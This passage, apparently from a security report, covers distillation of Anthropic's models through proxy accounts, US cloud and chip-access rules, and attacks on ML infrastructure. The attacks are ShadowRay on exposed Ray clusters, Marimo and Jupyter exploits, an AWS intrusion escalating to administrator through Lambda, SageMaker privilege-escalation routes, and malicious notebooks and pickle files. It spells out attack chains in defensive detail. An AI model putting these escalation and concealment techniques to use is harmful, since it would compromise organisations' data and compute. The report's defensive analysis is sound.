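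These figures are Anthropic's own, and it has published only a summary of the evidence behind them. Anthropic competes with the three laboratories and campaigns for US export controls, so it has reasons to emphasise the threat. The attribution is fairly persuasive, though, because it combines several kinds of evidence and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. Anthropic offers less support for its broader claim that the laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. It gives no measurement of how much the copied answers improved the laboratories' models.

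Anthropic doesn't say what the laboratories paid for access. They needed their own chips to train on what they collected, so an imitator that uses a proxy needs less computing power but still needs some.

### What providers can check

Sign-up checks range from confirming an email address to asking for a passport or company papers. A payment check can show that a card works and sometimes that the name matches, but it won't reveal a front company or a customer who resells access. Discounts and special programmes need particular care because they serve people who have little money or no track record, which makes impostors hard to tell from genuine applicants. Anthropic found that fraudsters most often exploited its accounts for education, security research and start-ups, and it has tightened verification for all three.

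Quotas limit the damage when a sign-up check fails. Large cloud providers commonly give new accounts little or no access to powerful GPUs until the customer requests more, which gives the provider a chance to ask questions. Quotas work better against large jobs than small ones. Eight H100s are enough for the GPT-2 run, and a provider that refused eight GPUs to every new customer would turn away many legitimate ones.

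Abuse detection depends on what the provider can observe. A company that runs a model receives every prompt in readable form, so it can look for telltale content as well as suspicious traffic. Anthropic has built classifiers (programs that sort requests into categories) to recognise distillation, and other tools to find accounts that act together. A company that rents out GPUs has less evidence. Constant heavy use might be cryptocurrency mining, but a training run looks the same. Innocent customers can also resemble a coordinated group. For example, 200 students doing the same exercise through one university's account would send very similar prompts.

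Banning an account helps only if the attacker has trouble replacing it. Proxies keep spare accounts so they can replace banned ones, and a customer banned by one company can move to another. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities, which makes moving harder. This sharing also makes mistakes more harmful, because an honest customer flagged in error could lose access to several services at once.

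### US rules on customers and remote access

The United States has proposed a general duty for cloud providers to identify their foreign customers but does not appear to have adopted one. An executive order of January 2021 required the Department of Commerce to draft the rule. Three years later, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, published the draft as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It covers US companies that sell "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented servers, storage and similar resources.

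The draft would require each provider to have a customer identification programme to verify who its foreign customers are. According to Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024), the draft also implements part of an October 2023 executive order on AI and covers the training of large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still described the rule as a proposal in March 2025 in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. Commerce doesn't seem to have finalised or withdrawn it since.

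Rules on remote access to chips have progressed further. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but for years a Chinese company could legally rent the same chips in a data centre outside China. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 that its export regulations did not cover computing power provided through the cloud, and confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

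That changed on 19 November 2026, when a new US rule took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that it wants to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

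"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores roughly 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The eight H100s in the GPT-2 budget are about 1% of that. The rule therefore targets companies that train large models and would not affect a fraudster who rents one machine, even one working for a company in a listed country.

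Operators can't avoid the threshold simply by spreading a customer's work over several sites, because BIS counts linked data centres together. The rule also applies when a data centre starts serving such customers after the chips have arrived. Data centres that were already serving them have 90 days from the effective date to get a licence. The rule is interim and open to public comment until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

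BIS is regulating the chips that make remote access possible, and Wiley Rein says the rule narrows the bureau's old position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, would give BIS direct authority over access itself. BIS could then issue licences for remote access and penalise violations, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* says the power would cover only uses that could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

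The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. An earlier version had passed the House in 2024 and died in the Senate. The advocacy group FDD Action was still campaigning for the new bill in late June (*H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), and the bill does not appear to have become law.

Two narrower measures also date from 2026. Since January, BIS has considered some sales of advanced chips to China case by case, and applicants must meet conditions that include customer checks and safeguards on remote access, according to Baker McKenzie. In June, two House members introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

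### Would tighter checks help?

Supporters of remote-access controls argue that a ban on buying chips makes little sense if the same customer can rent them. Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the Cloud Security Act, says adversaries are "simply renting what they can't buy". Anthropic adds that limiting access to chips restricts both model training and the scale of distillation. The argument for identity checks is that they make false accounts more expensive and give investigators a name to follow up, which matters most for attacks that nobody notices until later.

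The cloud industry has objected to the proposals' cost and vagueness. In its comments on the 2024 draft, the i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, argued that BIS's definition of the covered services was incoherent and that it had given too little guidance on what an adequate programme involves. It also said the draft ignored how little access some providers have to customer information. This is a serious problem with resellers, because the company that owns the machines may know only the reseller. The coalition wanted Commerce to promote abuse-prevention programmes vetted by the industry first.

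Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026) reports that technology companies expect the Remote Access Security Act to raise compliance costs and possibly cause privacy problems through stricter identity checks and monitoring. Even a rule that covers only foreign customers could affect everyone, because a provider has to ask all its customers where they are from to identify the foreign ones. The provider would then hold identity documents that thieves might want.

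The burden on honest researchers depends on the type of check. The Munich student could presumably have shown Google a passport, so an identity check alone would have caused little trouble. Requiring institutional backing or a formal project review might have prevented the replication. Larger laboratories have staff to handle such requirements.

If US cloud companies ask for identification and foreign ones don't, some attackers will use the foreign ones, and so will some honest customers who value their privacy. The November rule is harder to avoid this way because it applies to US-controlled chips in data centres around the world. But chips can also reach unauthorised users through third countries. Citing that risk, BIS used the same rule to add licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some US-headquartered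 companies.

For the smaller attacks in the budget, identity checks are more relevant than chip controls, since eight GPUs are far below the licensing threshold. A fraudster could still pass the checks with convincing false papers or pay somebody else to open the account. The three laboratories used proxies to get around Anthropic's ban on customers in China, and a legal duty to identify customers would have helped only if somebody had investigated who was using the proxies' accounts. The checks are likely to work best against people who open accounts by the thousand, because even a small extra cost per account adds up quickly.

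## How are exposed clusters and notebook servers taken over?

Attackers usually take over a cluster or notebook server by finding a service designed for a trusted network that its owner has exposed to the internet, or by finding software that fails to check who is connecting. Developers can publish a fix for a broken login check, but an exposed service may have no bug to fix. For example, if Ines's colleague opens the hospital's Ray dashboard to the internet to follow a training run from home, Ray still works as its developers intended.

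A server is much safer if strangers can't reach it or if its login check works, even when the other protection is missing, but for years Ray clusters on the internet had neither.

### How Ray accepts work

A Ray cluster has a head node, which coordinates the work, and usually several worker nodes. The head node runs a web dashboard for following the cluster's jobs and the Jobs API, which other programs use to submit jobs. A job can be any command the machine can run, such as one that starts a training script. Until November 2025 Ray had no built-in login, so anyone whose request reached the Jobs API could run code on the cluster.

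Several researchers, including those at the security company Bishop Fox (2023), reported the missing login and four other flaws in Ray. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray and sells a hosted version of it, fixed the other four but did not add a login. The public register lists the missing login as CVE-2023-48022, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

The lack of a login does not by itself open a private cluster to strangers. But Oligo Security, which sells attack-detection software, found that many ready-made templates for running Ray in the cloud set the dashboard to accept connections on every network interface. A firewall can still block strangers, but it may be the only barrier, and a data scientist who copies a template may not know to set one up.

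### The first ShadowRay campaign

In March 2024 Oligo Security reported that attackers had been using exposed Ray clusters for at least seven months. It named the flaw, CVE-2023-48022, ShadowRay, and the name is now used for the campaign too. The oldest trace was a reverse shell from 5 September 2023, 12 weeks before the CVE became public. In a reverse shell, the compromised machine connects out to the attacker, who can then run commands on the machine. Attackers use reverse shells because many firewalls restrict outgoing connections less than incoming ones.

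Oligo's researchers found hundreds of compromised clusters, most with many machines. The victims included medical companies, video analytics companies and universities. Most of the clusters already had reverse shells or cryptocurrency miners. One attacker's miners ranked 148th out of 3,216 in a mining pool, a group whose members combine their computing power and share the proceeds.

The clusters also held many credentials. Environment variables contained keys for OpenAI, the payment company Stripe, the messaging service Slack and production databases. Some machines had private keys for logging in to other machines, or tokens that would let an attacker replace a company's models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Many clusters ran with root access.

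The evidence is stronger for some of these losses than for others. Job histories showed that the attackers had copied password hashes, which are scrambled versions of passwords that an attacker can try to guess offline. For most of the databases, models and payment accounts, the researchers showed only that an intruder could have reached them.

Oligo's estimate that the affected machines and computing power could be worth almost a billion dollars should also be read with care. Oligo quotes a price of up to $858,480 a year to rent one GPU machine from AWS, and at that price a billion dollars would rent about 1,165 machines for a year. The estimate gives an idea of how much hardware the attackers could reach, but they would have earned far less from mining cryptocurrency on it.

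MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay* dates the campaign from September 2023 to March 2024. Those dates come from Oligo's report, so they don't independently confirm it. Oligo published its findings in March 2024, so the attackers may well have continued after that.

### ShadowRay 2.0

A second campaign got in the same way. Oligo's team found it in early November 2025. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) attribute it to different attackers, who used the name IronErn440, and say it may have begun in September 2024.

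The attackers sent a harmless test job to large numbers of addresses. Any cluster that ran the job contacted a server they were watching, which showed that the cluster was open. Compromised clusters then helped look for others, so the campaign partly spread itself. When one of the attackers' programs failed, they could read the error message in Ray's job history on the victim's dashboard and correct the program.

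Once inside, the attackers needed no further vulnerability to reach the rest of a cluster. Ray's scheduler decides which node runs each job, but a user can tie a job to a particular node. The attackers got a list of active nodes from Ray and tied a copy of their program to each one. This was lateral movement, but the scheduler handled it like any other job. A firewall or login in front of the Jobs API would have stopped the attackers before this stage. Once they had access, how far they could spread depended mainly on whether the owner had divided the work among separate clusters.

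A miner that uses too much computing power can be noticed because it slows down the owner's jobs. One of the attackers' programs therefore counted the processors and GPUs in a cluster and requested about 60% of them. Lumelsky and Elbaz still saw machines running at 99% or 100% of capacity. In one large cluster, 60% of the nodes were running at full capacity, so the limit there applied to the share of the cluster used, not to the load on each machine.

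The attackers hid their work in other ways too. They gave the miners names that resembled ordinary system processes. On some machines, Ray's dashboard showed GPU use of 0% while a miner was using the GPU.

The attackers competed with other criminals for the same machines. They shut down rival miners, blocked the mining pools their rivals used and changed firewall settings to keep newcomers out. They also installed a tool for flooding websites with traffic. They aimed it at a port that mining pools often use, so Lumelsky and Elbaz suspect the attackers were targeting competitors.

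Every 15 minutes, compromised machines checked a repository on GitLab, a code-hosting site, for new versions of the attackers' programs. GitLab removed the repository on 5 November after a report from Oligo. By 10 November the attackers had a new one on GitHub, a similar site. GitHub blocked their account on 17 November, and the attackers opened another within two hours. The takedowns cut off one source of updates, but the clusters were still open, so the attackers could return with a new address.

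One victim's cluster had a shared drive with 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets, representing several years of the company's work. Another cluster had more than a thousand active nodes and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. The attackers also copied the password for a production database, which gave full administrator access.

Lumelsky and Elbaz believe the attackers used a language model to write some of their programs, because the code contained the kind of explanatory notes and pointless messages that such models often produce. This is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial, and the attackers' techniques did not depend on using a language model.

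### How many clusters are exposed?

Lumelsky and Elbaz report more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Their charts use data from Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet. They acknowledge that some of the servers are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract and study attackers.

Other counts are far lower. Censys, a company that scans the internet, published the results of its search for exposed dashboards in *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024). Daily Security Review's *ShadowRay 2.0 Botnet Campaign Exploits Ray Clusters for Cryptomining* cites a figure from unnamed "security scans". Underhill's *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* (2026) reports two later Censys counts, which cover 43 AI tools together.

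| Date | Source | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Censys | 315 | Hosts with an exposed Ray dashboard |
| October 2025 | Underhill, citing Censys | About 183,000 | Internet addresses exposing any of 43 AI tools |
| November 2025 | Lumelsky and Elbaz | More than 230,000 | Ray servers, including some honeypots |
| Around November 2025 | Daily Security Review | More than 5,000 | Ray nodes |
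| July 2026 | Underhill, citing Censys | More than 294,000 | Internet addresses exposing any of 43 AI tools |

The scans may recognise Ray in different ways, and a host, a node and a server are not always the same thing. Those differences could explain a moderate gap, but probably not one between 5,000 and 230,000. The Censys count for October 2025 is also hard to reconcile with Oligo's, since Censys found fewer addresses for 43 tools than Oligo found for Ray alone a few weeks later. But Underhill does not say whether Ray is one of the 43, so the two counts may not overlap.

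The report on ShadowRay 2.0 is also somewhat inconsistent. It gives the total as more than 200,000 and more than 230,000 in different places. One chart caption describes this as a tenfold increase, which would imply an earlier total of at least 20,000 rather than a few thousand.

Publicity about the first campaign may have inflated the count by prompting researchers to set up Ray honeypots, and one operator can run them on many addresses. None of these counts shows how many real organisations have an open cluster, but the number is probably far below 230,000. Even a few hundred open clusters could matter, because a single cluster can contain a thousand machines.

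### Is the missing login a vulnerability?

In Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), Ray's maintainers argue that the missing login reported as CVE-2023-48022 is not "a vulnerability, or even a bug". They say Ray is meant to run whatever code its users send, so the security boundary lies outside the cluster, and anyone who can reach the dashboard already has permission to run code.

The maintainers had also not added a login because they feared that users might rely too heavily on it, stop worrying about the network and expose clusters that other flaws left open. The maintainers accepted that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add a login in a future release as an extra layer of defence.

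Oligo Security objects that this model does not match how people use Ray. The industry experts its researchers spoke to had never heard of the Jobs API or the CVE. Because the vendor objected, the CVE register marks the entry as "disputed". The label means only that the parties disagree, and the CVE Program does not decide who is right, but many security scanners skip disputed entries. In March 2024, Google's Open Source Vulnerabilities database (OSV) did not contain the flaw. A security team could therefore scan its systems, see no warning and conclude that its Ray cluster was safe.

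The OSV database has since added the flaw as *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), which Google last updated in October 2026. The entry lists a severity of 9.8 and still marks the flaw as disputed.

Removing the "disputed" label would have solved only part of the problem. Many scanners compare a program's version with a list of vulnerable versions. They would have flagged every Ray cluster, including those on well-protected private networks, and until late 2025 users had no version with a login to upgrade to. It is more useful to test whether strangers can connect to the cluster, and Anyscale released a free tool for this after the first campaign. But the tool helps only people who know to run it, and a scanner warning could have reached people who didn't.

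Both companies have a commercial interest in the dispute. Oligo sells a product that it says detects attacks conventional scanners miss, and Anyscale's paid version of Ray had a login when the free one did not. Anyscale's definition is coherent, since Ray is meant to run code. But the campaigns support Oligo's more practical point that many users did not know they had to build the protection themselves.

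### Ray adds a login

Ray now has the authentication its maintainers promised. Saglam (2025) announced it on behalf of Anyscale in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* on 21 November 2025, three days after Oligo published its report on ShadowRay 2.0. All parts of the cluster share one secret token, and Ray rejects requests without it.

According to the announcement, the login would be on by default, but in Ray 2.52.0, released five days later, users had to turn it on. On the day of the release, the security company VulnCheck registered the insecure default as a new vulnerability. According to the US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), VulnCheck withdrew the registration within a week at MITRE's request. The stated reasons were that the default was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model and that the registration conflicted with CVE-2023-48022.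 The database hides rejected entries from search results by default.

A different flaw had meanwhile shown that a cluster could be at risk without being on the internet. Saglam (2026) explains in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* that a malicious web page could use a developer's browser to reach a copy of Ray on the same laptop and run commands there. Ray had a check to block requests from browsers, but attackers could get around it. Version 2.52.0 fixed the flaw. The login token gives further protection because the malicious page can't read or guess it. This weakens the argument that a login adds little if the network is secure, and Anyscale now recommends turning on token login even for development on a single machine.

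The login was still optional in August 2026, but Ray's documentation describes a gradual change since then. Version 2.59 turns the login on for clusters that a script starts on the user's own machine, but only warns users who start a cluster by hand without a token. From version 2.61, Ray requires a token on every cluster unless the owner deliberately disables the login. Without a token, a head node started by hand will not run.

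The new default won't protect clusters that stay on old versions. The token never expires, Ray stores it in plain text, and it crosses the network unencrypted unless the operator adds encryption. Because all users share the same token, an attacker who copies it from one of them can submit jobs to the whole cluster.

### Marimo's unprotected terminal

Marimo is an open-source notebook program and a newer alternative to Jupyter. Unlike the old Ray, it was supposed to check who was connecting. On 8 April 2026, its maintainers disclosed CVE-2026-39987, a flaw in its browser-based terminal. Other connections to the server went through a login check, but the maintainers explain in SecurityWeek's *Critical Marimo Flaw Exploited Hours After Public Disclosure* (2026) that the terminal checked only which mode Marimo was running in and whether the machine supported terminals. A stranger who connected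 to it could run commands with all of Marimo's permissions.

Sysdig, a cloud security company, set up honeypots with the vulnerable version of Marimo at several cloud providers (*Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE*, 2026). The first attack came 9 hours and 41 minutes after the advisory. Nobody had published exploit code, but the advisory identified the unprotected connection, and using it took no special technique.

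| Time (UTC) | What happened | Time since the advisory |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April, 21:50 | Marimo's maintainers published the advisory | |
| 9 April, 07:31 | The attacker ran a short script to confirm that commands worked | 9 h 41 min |
| 07:33 | The attacker returned and looked around by hand | 9 h 43 min |
| 07:43 | The attacker came back, read a file of credentials and searched for login keys | 9 h 53 min |
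| 08:57 | The attacker repeated the test and read the credentials again | 11 h 7 min |

Sysdig says the attacker stole credentials in under three minutes, counting only the visit that began at 07:43. The theft took about 13 minutes from first contact. The credentials were realistic fakes, but on a real server, the AWS keys in that file could have given the attacker access to the owner's cloud account. The attacker seems to have wanted only credentials, since they installed no miner and left no way back in.

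Someone may have attacked a real Marimo server earlier than the first attack Sysdig recorded, because Sysdig set up its honeypots after the advisory came out and could see only attacks on its own machines. But only one address exploited the flaw in the first 12 hours, while another 125 scanned or probed the honeypots without exploiting it, so most of the danger to a typical Marimo user probably came later.

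Sysdig suggests that attackers are using AI to turn advisories into working attacks. The speed of this attack is weak evidence for that, since a person could have exploited such a simple flaw without AI, and Sysdig judged that the attacker explored the machine by hand. However, an AI agent carried out an intrusion through the same flaw in May 2026.

### What ten hours means for patching deadlines

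The Marimo advisory appeared at 10:50 p.m. London time, and the attack began at 8:31 the next morning. An organisation that installs updates monthly, or even daily, could easily have failed to patch in time.

On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, issued a directive that requires federal agencies to fix the riskiest flaws first. CyberScoop reports that agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four of the directive's risk criteria. That deadline is hard for a large organisation to meet, but the attacker on Sysdig's honeypot needed less than a seventh of that time.

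Sysdig describes the attack as part of a longer trend. It cites data from the Zero Day Clock, a project that tracks how soon attackers exploit published flaws, showing that the median time fell from 771 days in 2018 to hours in recent years. The median covers only flaws that attackers did exploit, so an organization with hundreds of outstanding updates will not necessarily be attacked through every one of them within hours, and the order in which it installs them still matters.

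A patching deadline also depends on the event it is counted from. When Sysdig published its report, the Marimo flaw had no CVE number and was not in CISA's catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities. An organisation that waited for either before patching would not yet have started. Anyscale fixed Ray's browser flaw on 26 November 2025, but CISA did not add it to the catalogue until 17 August 2026, according to Saglam. Federal civilian agencies then had three days to install the update, which had been available for nearly nine months.

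The owner of a notebook server on the internet has to block strangers' access before anyone announces a flaw, because fast patching can't be the main defence. Patching is still worthwhile, since an administrator who updated Marimo on the first morning would have been ahead of nearly everyone scanning for it. But administrators can only patch software they know about. Research teams often install notebooks without the usual security review, and Marimo is obscure enough for a central IT department to overlook.

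Installing an update does not protect credentials that an intruder has already copied. The CISA directive therefore also requires agencies to check the most dangerous cases for signs of a break-in. Sysdig recommends replacing any password or key stored on a Marimo server that was open to the internet.

### Exposed Jupyter servers

Attackers look for Jupyter servers that don't require a login. Jupyter asks for one by default, so these are usually servers whose owner has turned it off or is running a very old version. Help Net Security's *Jupyter Notebooks targeted by cryptojackers* describes a campaign that researchers at Cado Security uncovered. The attackers entered open servers through Jupyter's built-in terminal, briefly inspected the system and installed a cryptocurrency miner. Their program also hid its own processes, removed rival miners, left a key for getting back in and tried to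 spread to connected machines.

The same program copied credentials for the victim's cloud provider and sent them out through the messaging service Telegram. The researchers saw the attacker try to use them soon afterwards. An intruder in the cloud account may be a bigger problem than a miner that slows down a notebook, because the intruder is harder to notice. In this campaign, either the normal login or a firewall would probably have kept the attackers out.

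Jiang and colleagues report that the first ransomware attack on Jupyter took place in 2022. Misconfigured security settings let the attackers encrypt users' notebooks and demand payment to unlock them.

Jupyter's own code has had faults like Marimo's. To find out which kinds are most common, Jiang and colleagues examined 156 code repositories from three projects used to run notebooks on servers. A keyword search of 40,962 commits (recorded changes to the code) found 400 that seemed to concern security, and a language model matched 323 of those to a standard list of software weaknesses. When the researchers checked the matches by hand, most turned out to be automated scan reports from one repository, leaving 62 genuine security changes.

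| Type of weakness | Commits | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Protection mechanism failure | 19 | A defence is missing, incomplete or wrongly applied |
| Improper access control | 17 | The software gives access to someone who should not have it |
| Improper control of a resource through its lifetime | 12 | The software mishandles something it creates, uses or disposes of, such as a file |
| Improper adherence to coding standards | 8 | The code departs from accepted safe practice |
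| Improper neutralization | 4 | The software passes on harmful input without making it safe |
| Insufficient control flow management | 1 | Steps can run in an unsafe order |
| Improper handling of exceptional conditions | 1 | The software responds badly to errors or unusual events |

Fourteen of the 19 protection failures involved cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious web page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended. The flaw in Ray that affected developers' laptops also worked through the victim's browser. Notebook programs are prone to such attacks because they receive commands through a web page.

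The 17 access-control changes are the closest to the Marimo case. Developers often made them by adding a login check to a part of the software that had none. For example, the developers of nbgitpuller, a tool that copies shared files into a user's notebook server, fixed a flaw by requiring a login at every connection point.

These numbers describe code changes, not successful attacks. The keyword search would also have missed any fix that its developers described vaguely, as some do on purpose to avoid alerting attackers. And a study of code can't count servers whose owners turned off the login, as happened in many of the attacks on Jupyter.

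## How do stolen credentials and untrusted code give attackers a workspace?

A firewall and a working login keep strangers off a notebook server, but they don't stop an attacker who has a valid key or whose code the server's user has installed. In both cases the attacker works with permissions the owner has granted, so the damage depends on what those permissions allow.

### From a public bucket to administrator in eight minutes

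*AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an attack that Sysdig's researchers observed on 28 November 2025. The attacker searched for AWS storage buckets with the sort of names that common AI tools use, and found working credentials in public ones. These buckets held documents for the victim's AI models to consult when answering questions.

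The credentials belonged to a user account that the victim had probably set up to automate work in Bedrock, Amazon's service for running language models. The account had limited rights in Bedrock and read-only access to much of what the victim kept on AWS. It could also change the code of functions in Lambda, a service that runs short programs on demand.

The attacker first tried to take on roles with names such as "sysadmin" and "netadmin", and failed. But an existing Lambda function ran under an execution role with administrator rights, so any code in the function had those rights. The attacker rewrote the function's code three times. One version targeted a user called adminGH, who was not an administrator despite the name. A later version created a new key for a user who was an administrator.

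The attacker did all this within eight minutes of stealing the credentials. Brucato and Clark think a language model wrote the attacker's code, which would help explain the speed, but a slower attacker with the same permissions could have done the same things.

The report counts 19 compromised identities, made up of five users and 14 sessions. The sessions ran under six roles, so the attacker controlled 11 distinct users and roles. The attacker issued new keys for four existing users and created the fifth, an administrator. Having so many identities made the attacker harder to follow. It also made the attacker harder to remove, because any identity the victim overlooked would have let the attacker back in.

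The attacker also tried to enter other accounts through an administrative role that AWS creates by default in an organisation's member accounts. Those attempts failed, but that is weak evidence of how well the victim had protected its other accounts, because one target was the organisation's main account, where the role doesn't exist, and some of the account numbers did not belong to the organisation.

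With administrator access, the attacker copied stored passwords, logs, source code and internal files. They also ran several language models through Bedrock at the victim's expense, which is a form of LLMjacking.

### A GPU machine at $32.77 an hour

The attacker then tried five times to start a p5.48xlarge, an AWS machine with eight H100s, but AWS had too little capacity each time. The attacker settled for a p4d.24xlarge, which has eight A100s, an older type of GPU.

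At $32.77 an hour, that machine would have cost the victim about $786 a day, or $23,600 over a 30-day month, not counting storage. The attacker shut it down after five minutes, when it had cost about $2.73, and Brucato and Clark don't know why.

A script that the attacker stored in one of the victim's buckets would have started a similar machine running JupyterLab, Jupyter's newer interface, and exposed it to the internet. The attacker had already created a firewall rule that allowed connections from any address. The attacker could still have used the GPUs through the notebook even if the victim had cancelled every stolen AWS key.

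Brucato and Clark found JupyterLab only in the script and don't show that it ever ran. The script doesn't turn off Jupyter's default token, so the server would probably have required that token but not an AWS login. The script also relies on training code from a web address that doesn't exist, so it couldn't have trained a model as written. The attacker may have wanted to train a model or sell the computing power.

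| Stage | Did a limit hold? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the first key | No | The bucket was public and the key was a long-term one |
| Taking on an administrator's role directly | Yes, at first | The stolen account could not use those roles |
| Becoming an administrator through Lambda | No | The account could change a function that had administrator rights |
| Entering other accounts | Yes | The attempts failed, partly because the attacker chose unsuitable targets |
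| Running language models | No | The attacker could use a wide range of models, and the victim had not turned on logging for them |
| Starting a p5 machine | Only by chance | AWS had too little capacity |
| Starting a p4d machine | No | The attacker chose to stop it |

AWS gives a different error when a customer exceeds a quota, so the victim's quota was probably high enough for a p5 machine too, and the attacker might have got one on another day. Keeping the key out of the bucket would have prevented this attack, and giving the Lambda function's role fewer permissions would have blocked the attacker's route to administrator rights.

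### How a minor account can open a colleague's notebook

Several SageMaker permissions are as easy to underrate as the permission to update a function's code, which sounds like routine maintenance. Suppose an attacker steals the AWS key of a trainee on Ines's team at the hospital. The trainee can't access the X-rays, but Ines's execution role can, so the attacker needs to run code under her role to reach them.

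One way is through a login link, which SageMaker can generate to take whoever opens it straight into a user's workspace without a password or physical security key. According to ai-redteam, a blog about attacks on AI systems, many organisations treat permission to create these links as a low-risk "read" permission and include it in a general role for data scientists, often without restricting it to the user's own profile. If the hospital has done this, the attacker can request a link to Ines's workspace and use her role to read the X-rays.

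A notebook link works as a credential. The mistake is understandable, because creating a link changes nothing in the account and returns only a web address. One of AWS's sample policies lets people start a notebook, stop it or create a link to it only if the notebook has a tag naming them as its owner.

Attackers can also use start-up scripts. SageMaker can run a script whenever a notebook starts, usually to install software or adjust settings. In *Privilege escalation with SageMaker and there's more hiding in execution roles*, Grzelak, of the security company Plerion, showed that anyone who can change this script and restart the notebook can run code under the notebook's execution role.

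This works because AWS checks whether a user has permission to assign a role to a notebook only when the role is assigned. The trainee might not be allowed to give a notebook Ines's role, but Ines's notebook already has it, and changing the script doesn't trigger another check. Grzelak notes that the same gap exists in Lambda, where the November attacker exploited it.

AWS calls these scripts "lifecycle configurations". They always run with root access, so an administrator can't block this attack by turning off root access for users. AWS warns that the scripts also have the full privileges of the execution role. Grzelak hesitates to call this behavior a vulnerability and considers it a side effect of the platform's design.

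An attacker may not need an existing notebook. SageMaker groups users into domains, which normally have separate roles to keep teams apart. Palo Alto Networks' *Securing Amazon SageMaker* (2024) shows that the permissions from the quick set-up let a notebook user list all the roles in the account, create a new notebook under another domain's role and open it with a login link. The default policy stopped ordinary users from altering domains and user profiles, but that restriction did not cover notebooks.

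The same researchers went further by exploiting an optional policy for automating the steps of model building. The policy let a notebook user create a Lambda function and give it roles not meant for SageMaker. If the customer had connected the data platform Databricks to AWS, one of those roles had full control over the account's users and permissions. They showed that a notebook user could then become an administrator of the whole account.

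Stolen credentials and untrusted code are more dangerous when execution roles have broad permissions. According to AWS's *Permissions management*, the execution role often has the widest permissions because many customers use one role for training, data processing and running finished models. AWS has since narrowed some of the default role's permissions, but SentinelOne's *Understanding Threat Vectors in Using Amazon SageMaker AI* notes that the change applies only to newly created roles. A hospital that set up SageMaker years ago may still have the older, broader role.

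Researchers demonstrated all of these SageMaker examples, and none reports an attacker using them. The November attacker looked up the victim's SageMaker models and training jobs, but Brucato and Clark don't mention an attempt to enter a notebook. The danger is still plausible, because that attacker used the same kind of gap in Lambda within minutes of getting in.

### Notebooks that run somebody else's code

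Ines can also let an attacker in without losing a credential, by running code the attacker wrote. A stranger's notebook usually does nothing until she runs it, but people tend to run shared notebooks to see the results. One short line in a long notebook can download a much larger program.

MITRE's Google Colab case demonstrates this with a malicious notebook that reads the victim's files. Colab asks users whether a notebook may access their Google Drive, and they may have a good reason to agree, such as loading their own data. Once they do, the drive appears as an ordinary folder, and any code in the notebook can read the files and send them elsewhere. The victim has to run the code and allow access to the drive, but both are normal steps in using a shared notebook.

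On SageMaker, untrusted code can also obtain the execution role's credentials. SentinelOne's researchers demonstrated this by opening a reverse shell from a notebook with default internet access and extracting the credentials.

### Model files that contain programs

Pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects, is the best-known model file format that can run code. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can run other programs. The security company Rapid7 found attackers using pickle-based model files on Hugging Face to deliver remote access trojans, which give an outsider control of a machine.

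Some models also come with separate Python files. When researchers invent a new kind of model, standard software may not be able to use its weights, so they publish code that can. Users turn on a setting that allows the code to run, and it then has the same access to the machine as any other program they start.

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) counted the repositories with this kind of custom code on five model-sharing platforms.

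| Platform | Share with custom code | Repositories with custom code | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 1.7% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |
| OpenCSG | 3.2% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| ModelScope | 4.6% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |

Only a small share of models on Hugging Face have custom code, but new kinds of model often need it, and researchers are keen to try them. Of the models with custom code, 64% generate text. The platform gained 4,898 repositories with custom code in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 and Alibaba released Qwen-3.

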